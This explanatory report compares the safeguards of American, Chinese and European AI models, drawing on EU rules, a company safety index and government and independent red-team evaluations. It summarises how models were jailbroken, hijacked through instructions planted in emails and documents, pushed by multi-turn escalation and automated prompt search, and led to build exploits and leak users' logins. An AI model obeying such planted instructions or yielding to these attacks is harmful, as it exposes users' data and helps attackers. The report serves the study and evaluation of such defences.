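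The duties related to misuse in the EU's AI Act apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how often a model must refuse harmful requests. But the Commission can demand further safeguards if it finds a developer's measures inadequate, which gives it more power over those measures than California has.

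The Act exempts open-source models from only some of its duties. A developer that publishes a model's weights, along with information about its design and use, under a free and open licence doesn't have to provide the technical documentation. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very large model can't avoid the testing and mitigation duties by publishing the weights.

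Some capable Chinese models may nevertheless fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying its January 2025 reasoning model, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to the company's 2024 technical report. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the main training run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion calculations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Later models may well exceed the European threshold, but outsiders can't tell unless they know how much text the developer used.

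The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model off the European market. These penalties are a serious threat to a foreign company with European customers. But a company that only publishes weights has less to lose, and an order against it would not remove the copies that Europeans already have.

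### What companies do voluntarily

Because American and European law leaves so much to developers, what they do voluntarily matters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition of its index. It gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts graded the companies. Each company's overall score is its average across the six areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

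| Company | Base | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | D |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
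| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D- |

American-owned companies take the top four places, but the three companies with failing overall grades are xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). Mistral ranks last, even though Europe has the broadest AI law.

The index arguably favors Western habits of disclosure. A company with good private safeguards but little public documentation would score badly. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company has signed international pledges and whether it answered the institute's survey. Others depend on published safety frameworks and whistleblower policies. American companies have long used such documents to show they are responsible, whereas Chinese companies mainly have to satisfy a regulator.

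The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and government standards, which are common in China. For this reason, it gave its graders a summary of Chinese regulation, and the panel included Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The graders still disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

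Disclosure habits can't explain the whole ranking, since xAI and Mistral are Western companies and score below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But they seem to widen the gap at the top. Anthropic leads Z.ai by almost 1.8 points overall, but by only one full letter grade on current harms, the area that relies most on tests of the models themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also do better than Meta and xAI in that area. The current harms grade covers privacy, military work and past incidents as well as safeguards. Still, limited disclosure alone probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's D-, because its models, like Mistral's, did much worse than the other companies' on the safety benchmarks.

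## Government tests of Chinese models against American ones

A model can pass China's national tests and still help with an attack. The main official evidence on whether Chinese models do this comes from CAISI and, in the second half of 2026, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body.

CAISI tests Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to, and it has no matching instruction for models from allied countries such as France. It also isn't neutral, since its duties, set out on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include working towards "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now say instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese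 Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order explains the centre's new name, though most people still call it CAISI. Still, CAISI has published results that reflect well on a Chinese model, and its methods are fairly detailed.

The evaluations differ a lot in how much they cover:

| Published | Chinese models | Tester | Evidence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | Jailbreaks, agent hijacking, political narratives |
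| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Political narratives only |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking and biology requests, jailbreaks, agent hijacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | CAISI and UK AISI | Whether safeguards stopped hacking tasks |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI | Whether the model refused hacking tasks |

### DeepSeek, September 2025

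CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured skills such as programming and mathematics. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than using the developers' own services. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of the others. The DeepSeek results therefore don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek runs around its own chatbot.

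CAISI's jailbreak test combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. According to NIST, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, on subjects such as phishing and malware. The two accounts differ slightly, but the gap in both is far too large to be explained by how a grader scored a few borderline replies.

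These figures are for models under attack. NIST's announcement doesn't say how often the models complied with the same requests made plainly. That rate could be far lower, as with the imaginary model A. The 94% figure is strong evidence that R1-0528's refusals were easy to bypass, but it doesn't show that the model had none.

NIST also gives a single figure for the four American models, so it doesn't show separate results for gpt-oss, the only one of them that anyone can download. If TechRepublic's range covers all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 12% of the requests under a jailbreak. That would mean an open-weight model can be much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's models were.

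The hijacking test concerned agents. In earlier work on agent hijacking, CAISI used AgentDojo, a testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, in one kind of attack, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none. If that is right, a company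 that built an email assistant on V3.1 would have put its customers' data at serious risk.

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" responses echoing Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is a good reason not to rely on DeepSeek's models for Chinese history, but it doesn't show whether they would help a criminal.

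CAISI described the results more cautiously than the Commerce Secretary, who said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, CAISI said that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model in the report was not a claim that the model was superior to any other.

### Two evaluations with little on safeguards

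CAISI's next published evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The evaluation reported no tests of malicious requests, jailbreaks or hijacking. Its only result related to safeguards was a "CCP alignment score", CAISI's measure of political narratives.

CAISI has a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points for each question in its dataset, and a model's score is the average percentage of those points that its answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, and 7% in English. Its scores in Spanish and Arabic were very low. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so these scores can't be compared directly with the earlier DeepSeek results.

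CAISI's score measures whether a model repeats talking points, while Pan and Xu counted refusals. A model that declines to discuss a dissident would presumably do well on CAISI's measure and badly on theirs. A tester who used only English would miss most of the effect in this model.

The evaluation did measure hacking skill, which affects how much harm a model without safeguards could do. Kimi K2 Thinking was roughly level with gpt-oss, an American model that people could already download. It solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 42.2% for gpt-oss and about 66% for GPT-5 and Opus 4. On Cybench, another hacking benchmark, it solved 40%, compared with 49.5% for gpt-oss and 73.5% for GPT-5.

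CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published only capability and cost results. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a lag of about two months. In July, CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models.

### GLM-5.2, July 2026

The evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the most informative of the series because CAISI tested several kinds of safeguard on the same model. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely, because Z.ai seemed to offer customers that version. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of its published benchmark results, which makes it less likely that a faulty set-up affected the findings.

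For comparison, CAISI used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Only the American models had service-level filters, and this difference affects any conclusion about nationality.

#### Hacking questions

CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and other malicious code, sabotage, and evading common security defences. It included a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each one because attackers and defenders do much of the same security work, and it is hard to say whether a model should refuse a request that could come from either.

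GLM-5.2 fully complied with a low percentage of these requests, even under the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI calls the model "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks in hacking and biology. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own, so outsiders had little way of knowing this beforehand.

#### Exploit-development tasks

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The full benchmark uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. It then works as an agent, writing and running code to build the most powerful exploit it can.

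GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10), so the result doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 would never refuse. But it would be very surprising from a model that usually refused.

A model that complies with requests to write exploits isn't necessarily good at writing them. On the full benchmark, which awards points for each stage an exploit reaches, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. With their service-level filters off, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%.

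#### Biology questions

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese models. It also gave more relevant detail than the American models. The gap with the American models remained whether or not CAISI used a jailbreak.

The lack of a biological weapons test in China's national standard may not explain this, because the standard has no test for malware either, and GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious hacking questions. Either Z.ai trained the model to refuse some things that the standard doesn't test for, or the model learned to refuse them some other way.

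The American companies' filters probably account for part of the gap. CAISI left on any filters the developers had set up for particular subjects, so it isn't clear how much of the American models' restraint was trained into the weights. The questions were "sensitive", but CAISI doesn't describe them all as malicious. Some people who ask such questions are biologists, and a model that answers more often is more dangerous but also more useful to them.

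#### Agent hijacking

CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on each model. It paired four malicious tasks with three places to hide the attack (emails, calendar events and documents), for 12 combinations. For each combination, it found the attack that worked best on a practice set and then used that attack on new scenarios, much as a real attacker would. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

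Resistance to public attacks can be misleading, because a developer can train a model on those attacks. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that keeps devising new attacks tailored to the model. It tested one malicious task, with one hiding place for the attack, in five separate runs. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds of attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models.

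CAISI summed up the model's safeguards and security as "mixed", a much milder verdict than the one on DeepSeek ten months earlier.

### Why the wording changes the result

The hacking questions and the ExploitBench tasks differ in two ways, and either could explain why a model would refuse to discuss an attack and then build an exploit.

One difference is the stated purpose. A request that mentions breaking into somebody's network closely resembles the examples a model has learned to refuse. An ExploitBench task contains a flaw, a patch and an instruction to write an exploit. Security teams also write exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is and how urgently people need to install the patch, so the model can't tell from the text whether it is working for one of those teams or for a thief.

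Refusing all such work would also deprive defenders of a useful tool, so a developer might reasonably decide that the model should accept exploit work unless the user reveals a bad motive. American developers can also screen requests with service-level filters and account monitoring. CAISI had the filters turned off for its tests of hacking skill "to reduce refusals", which suggests the public versions would have refused or blocked some of the work. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 comes with no such filters or monitoring.

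The other difference is that the 30 questions each arrived as a single chat message, while the ten tasks involved long stretches of work with software tools. Refusals that work in a chat often fail when the same model acts as an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time in a chat, but 74% when the model controlled a web browser and the testers simply asked for the harmful action. In another experiment, by Chiang and colleagues, the underlying model refused every malicious task in a chat, but a web agent using that model failed to refuse 46.6% of them.

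Nobody has fully explained this. Developers may have trained models to refuse mainly by using chat questions, which differ from the long series of commands and error messages in agent work. Agent work also divides a harmful goal into small steps, such as opening a file or running a test, that each look harmless.

CAISI attributes GLM-5.2's compliance to the absence of "overtly malicious framing". That is plausible, but CAISI's tests changed the purpose and the format together, so they can't show which mattered more. A tester could separate the two by adding a criminal purpose to the same ExploitBench tasks. If the model still complied, the format would be the more likely explanation.

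The agent problem also affects models made outside China, as the GPT-4o result shows. The survey also reports that Mistral Large 2, a French model, reached a harm score of 82.2% on malicious agent tasks without any jailbreak. This is one of the few figures in this debate for a model from outside both the United States and China.

The exploit tasks probably matter more for judging GLM-5.2 than the malicious questions do. Few professional criminals would tell a chatbot their intentions, so refusing users who do will mostly stop people who are careless or curious.

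### Kimi K3, July 2026

CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release on July 16, 2026, before the company was due to publish the weights. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. The two agencies could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They were measuring skill, and did not use a set of malicious questions or any jailbreaks. They had also switched off the American models' service-level filters, so the result can't show that Kimi K3 refuses less than the American models the public uses. But it does show that a user could have Kimi K3 work on an attack without first defeating its safeguards.

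The model was still much less skilled than the strongest ones:

| | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which it achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

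The 76% average is for leading American models, which Shen (2026) does not name in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Arbitrary code execution, the most serious result an exploit can achieve, lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 made partial progress in exploiting many of the flaws, but it never produced an exploit that achieved arbitrary code execution.

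The network attack took place on a "cyber range", a simulated company network that experts build for practice. This one, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 completed the attack once. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. Real networks would often be harder to attack, because this range had no defenders watching it, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route to the target.

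Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in the network attack. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points between models probably means little.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026

By December, Moonshot's models had mostly caught up in skill with the most capable American models from the summer. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model, whose weights the company published in November, with an Anthropic model from June. The institute built three new ranges with better defences, including real-time antivirus software.

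Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. This is effectively a tie, given so few attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version of the range, and neither model completed the hardest one, Zero Energy. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, so Moonshot's model had matched the American frontier of six months earlier.

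Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and UK AISI said it "did not need to jailbreak or modify it" (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Each successful attack cost about $42. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), the institute ran Kimi as released, through an online service, but disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5. If Moonshot ran that service, any filter it uses there also failed to stop the attacks. As with Kimi K3, the test compares the models' skill but not their safeguards.

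### What changed after September 2025

The clearest improvement is in resistance to jailbreaks. In September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied 94% of the time under a common jailbreak. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even though CAISI's method was harsher in one respect: it tested each model with whichever of 30 jailbreaks worked best on it. But the two tests used different requests, and Z.ai had had months to train its model against jailbreaks that were already public. A new jailbreak written specifically for GLM-5.2 might work much better.

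Hijacking results improved too, from a DeepSeek model that was 12 times as easy to hijack as American ones to a Z.ai model that no public attack could hijack. Both comparisons are between different companies. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, including the newer DeepSeek V4, so Z.ai may have improved while its Chinese competitors improved less or not at all. A blanket statement about "Chinese models" is harder to defend now than in 2025, when CAISI had published jailbreak and hijacking results only for DeepSeek.

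The gap in biology remained in July 2026, though it was smaller for GLM-5.2 than for the other Chinese models. None of the three Chinese models that the two institutes tested on realistic hacking tasks in 2026 refused. This matters more than it would have a year earlier because the models are now much better at hacking. In late 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking was at about the level of gpt-oss, so an attacker gained little from its willingness to help. Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into a simulated, defended company network for the price of a restaurant meal.

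## Whether nationality explains the difference

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 can't show whether a model's country of origin affects its safeguards. The American models in its safeguard tests were all closed and had filters, while the Chinese ones were all open-weight and had none. If the Chinese models answer more biology questions, the cause could be the country, the missing filters or the habits of particular companies. No statistical method can separate these causes, because the tests included no American open-weight model.

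The comparison matches the choice an attacker faces, so it is reasonable evidence about what a determined outsider can get from each model. It is much weaker evidence about how carefully Z.ai trained its model, or about what Z.ai's own customers can get from it.

GLM-5.2 also refused nothing in SaferAI's test. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web. The Next Web does not report whether SaferAI used Z.ai's hosted service or the bare weights. If it used the service, any filter that Z.ai runs there let every task through, and the lack of filters in CAISI's tests would explain less of the gap. UK AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service and also met no refusals. But SaferAI's American comparison was Claude, which has some of the strongest safeguards of any model.

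Anthropic's test of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has the same weakness, because it compares a competitor's downloadable model with Anthropic's fully protected product. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never worked on "safeguarded Claude models". The GLM-5.3 figures are alarming even without the comparison. Fasano and colleagues also write that GLM-5.3, unlike other frontier models, lacks meaningful safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with how cheaply other testers broke two American models that summer.

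### Open-weight models from both countries

A fairer test compares American and Chinese models that anyone can download. The broadest recent one is an index that Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues built for EuroSafeAI, a European AI safety group, and describe in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

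Developers may have trained their models on public benchmarks, so responses to the original wording don't count towards the score. Emmerson and colleagues instead reworded each item, changed its tone or framing, and asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed the item in a realistic scenario with a made-up job for the model, background documents and earlier conversation. The score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The worst-case score counts only the model's worst response to each item.

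| Open-weight model | Developer's base | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | United States | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| GLM 5 (Z.ai) | China | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | China | 79.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | United States | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | United States | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 64.3 | 33.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | United States | 60.7 | 32.6 |
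| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 60.3 | 30.8 |

The four American models average 72.2 and the four Chinese models 71.8. Their worst-case averages are 46.2 and 46.0. With only four models on each side, this near-tie is partly luck, and replacing one Llama model with a second gpt-oss model would probably widen the American lead to a few points. But scores within each country span more than 20 points, so knowing that an open-weight model is Chinese is very little help in predicting its score.

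The seven American closed models in the index average 82.8. Comparing them with the Chinese open-weight models, roughly as CAISI did, shows a gap of 11 points. Almost all of that gap disappears when the comparison uses American open-weight models instead.

The same data suggest that open release isn't the real cause either. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores within about a point of the average for its two closed models, and Google's Gemma 4 comes within a point and a half of its closed Gemini 3.6 Flash. The American open-weight average is lower than the closed average mainly because it includes Meta's models, while the closed average includes Anthropic's. On this index, the company that developed a model explains more of the difference in scores than nationality or open release does. This applies to models as released, before anyone has altered the weights.

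CAISI's exploit tasks left open whether GLM-5.2 complied because nobody stated a malicious purpose or because it was working as an agent. Emmerson and colleagues' scenarios help answer this because they keep the harmful request the same and change only the setting. GLM-5.2 did slightly better in them than on the original wording, 81.1 against 77.3, so the missing purpose seems the more likely explanation. This is only weak evidence, because reading some documents and a chat history is very different from taking hundreds of steps with software tools. In the same scenarios, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72.1 to 51.5, and Google's Gemma 4 fell from 79.4 to 66.2.

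#### Longer conversations

An older comparison is less favourable to the Chinese models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, an American technology company. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also attacked it over several turns, for instance by escalating gradually from harmless questions, or by splitting a request into parts and reassembling the answers.

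| Open-weight model | Developer's base | Single-prompt attacks that worked | Multi-turn attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | United States | 15% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | United States | 6% | 40% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | China | 7% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | United States | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | China | 13% | 86% |
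| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | United States | 17% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 22% | 93% |

Single prompts drew harmful answers from the American and Chinese models about equally often, 11% and 13% of the time on average. Over several turns, the averages were 52% and 71%. Gemma 3 1B accounts for a good part of that difference. With only about a billion weights, it may sometimes fail to produce a harmful answer because it can't keep track of a long conversation. Without it, the American average rises to 60%, which still leaves an 11-point gap between three American models and three Chinese ones.

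Chang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to each company's goals. Meta expects the businesses that use Llama to add their own safeguards. Mistral warned that its model had no moderation mechanisms. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety in their technical reports, whereas Z.ai published results on safety benchmarks and admitted there was room for improvement. This explanation is inferred from company documents, but it fits the ranking better than nationality does, since Llama is almost level with Qwen and Z.ai's model beats Microsoft's.

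#### One company, two very different results

Alibaba's Qwen models show that it is risky to generalise even about a single company. In *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models' safety and security, two open-weight Qwen3.5 models score above 99 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks. The highest-scoring closed model, Claude 4.5, scores 98.5. OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model scores 91.9, GPT-5 scores 90.2 and Google's Gemini 3 scores 70.4.

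Most of the differences come from PAIR, an attack in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the target's replies. The two Qwen3.5 models score 99 and 98 against PAIR, GPT-5 scores 75, and Gemini 3 scores 20. DeepSeek-R1 scores 51.8 overall, almost the same as OpenAI's older GPT-4o at 51.4.

Yet Cisco's multi-turn attacks worked on the previous generation of Qwen 86% of the time. Alibaba may have greatly improved Qwen's refusals since then, or it may have trained Qwen3.5 on well-known attacks like the ones in *aiXamine*. A newer model, Qwen 3.7 Flash, scores a middling 72.3 on the EuroSafeAI index, so a near-perfect score against public jailbreaks probably doesn't mean near-perfect safeguards.

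The cloud company Ubicloud found a similar division among Chinese developers. On a set of standard safety benchmarks, Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, both scored within 1.4 points of Claude. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost 15 points below Nemotron. These results come from a vendor's blog, which is weak evidence, and Ubicloud warns buyers against relying on these benchmarks alone. But DeepSeek also does badly in the stronger studies, and it was the only Chinese developer included in the 2025 test that did most to establish the claim about Chinese models.

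### American closed models against one another

Closed models from American companies have substantially different safeguards, which would be unexpected if nationality were the main cause. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in California, describes July 2026 tests of four such models under the same attacks.

FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software that recombines them into new jailbreaks, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as hacking, and estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one.

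| Model | Universal jailbreaks found by automated search | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Breaking Grok 4.5 for hacking alone cost an estimated $24. When an expert steered the search, the number of universal jailbreaks rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The two strongest models aren't necessarily secure, since FAR.AI tested only a sample of known attacks and an expert could invent others. The costs measure how long the search takes, not the price of a working jailbreak.

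FAR.AI tested no Chinese models, so its results don't show whether GLM-5.2 would have cost more or less to break than Grok. They do show that American developers don't share a common standard. A business that chose Grok over a Chinese model because Grok is American would have got safeguards that an attacker could defeat for less than the price of a video game.

Gentler tests can miss this. xAI's hacking score on the EuroSafeAI index is second only to Anthropic's, but that index only rewords requests and changes their setting. It doesn't search for the one combination that gets through. Google's models also do well on gentler tests. *A Safety Report*, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, found that Gemini 3 Pro gave safe responses 88% of the time on standard benchmarks, just behind GPT-5.2 at 92%, yet FAR.AI broke the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro's successor for a few hundred dollars.

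Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the American lead on the EuroSafeAI index. The other American-owned models, from Google, xAI and Meta, average 73.0, while the five Chinese models, including Qwen 3.7 Flash, average 71.9. American conditions, such as competition for cautious business customers or the threat of lawsuits, may have contributed to Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher scores, but they can't by themselves explain them, because Google, xAI and Meta work under the same conditions.

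### Broader surveys of developers

In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to keep terrorists from exploiting technology, ran a pilot benchmark on 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The developers came from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The testers sent each request for help with terrorism as a single message, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions, and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

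Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help, beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Two models that outsiders had modified to stop refusing raise this average somewhat. Models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway, and a tester who searched replies for an apology would have counted many of those as refusals.

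Models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research. CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2's handling of exploit work, and here it appears across models from five countries.

Tech Against Terrorism published no averages by country, but it named Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, as the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. It concluded that the main dividing line was not between open and closed models either. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed, and it used single messages, which are about the easiest test a model can face. A ranking based on longer conversations might look different.

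Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, has tracked models from 15 leading developers since 2025. Its first report, for the third quarter of that year, found that open-weight and closed models had broadly similar safeguards except in biology, where open-weight models did notably worse. Biology is also where CAISI found its most consistent gap. If open-weight models from every country are weaker in biology, part of that gap reflects open release rather than Chinese development.

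Concordia also tested models against 31 jailbreak methods. Only 40% scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. It used a risk index for each subject to measure changes over time. The index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. The index for Grok rose sharply in loss of control, and the index for Hunyuan, made by the Chinese company Tencent, rose steeply in biology. Risk trends therefore differed among Chinese companies, as they did among American ones.

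In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Both reports can be true if models gained dangerous skills faster than developers improved their refusals. Concordia also introduced a new version of its monitoring platform in July, which may affect comparisons with earlier figures.

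### Models from neither country

There is little comparable evidence on other foreign models, and most of it concerns the French company Mistral. Mistral does worse than any American or Chinese developer in the tests that include it. Its two models on the EuroSafeAI index average 48.0 and 44.8, at least 12 points below the weakest Chinese model. The company scores 9.4 out of 100 on weapons of mass destruction, compared with 29.2 for DeepSeek and 62.8 for Z.ai. Its older Mistral Large 2 was the easiest model to break in Cisco's test, both with single prompts and over several turns.

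Among the foreign developers' models that these researchers measured, the weakest safeguards were in those of Mistral, a company based in an allied democracy and subject to the European Union's AI Act. Chinese politics, Chinese law and rivalry with the United States don't easily explain this. A more ordinary explanation is that Mistral sells models for businesses to customise and leaves much of the safety work to them, as Meta does with Llama.

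Falcon3's good result in the terrorism pilot suggests that nationality doesn't explain the difference, but it is only one result. Falcon3 is also small by current standards, and a small model can seem safe partly because it knows less.

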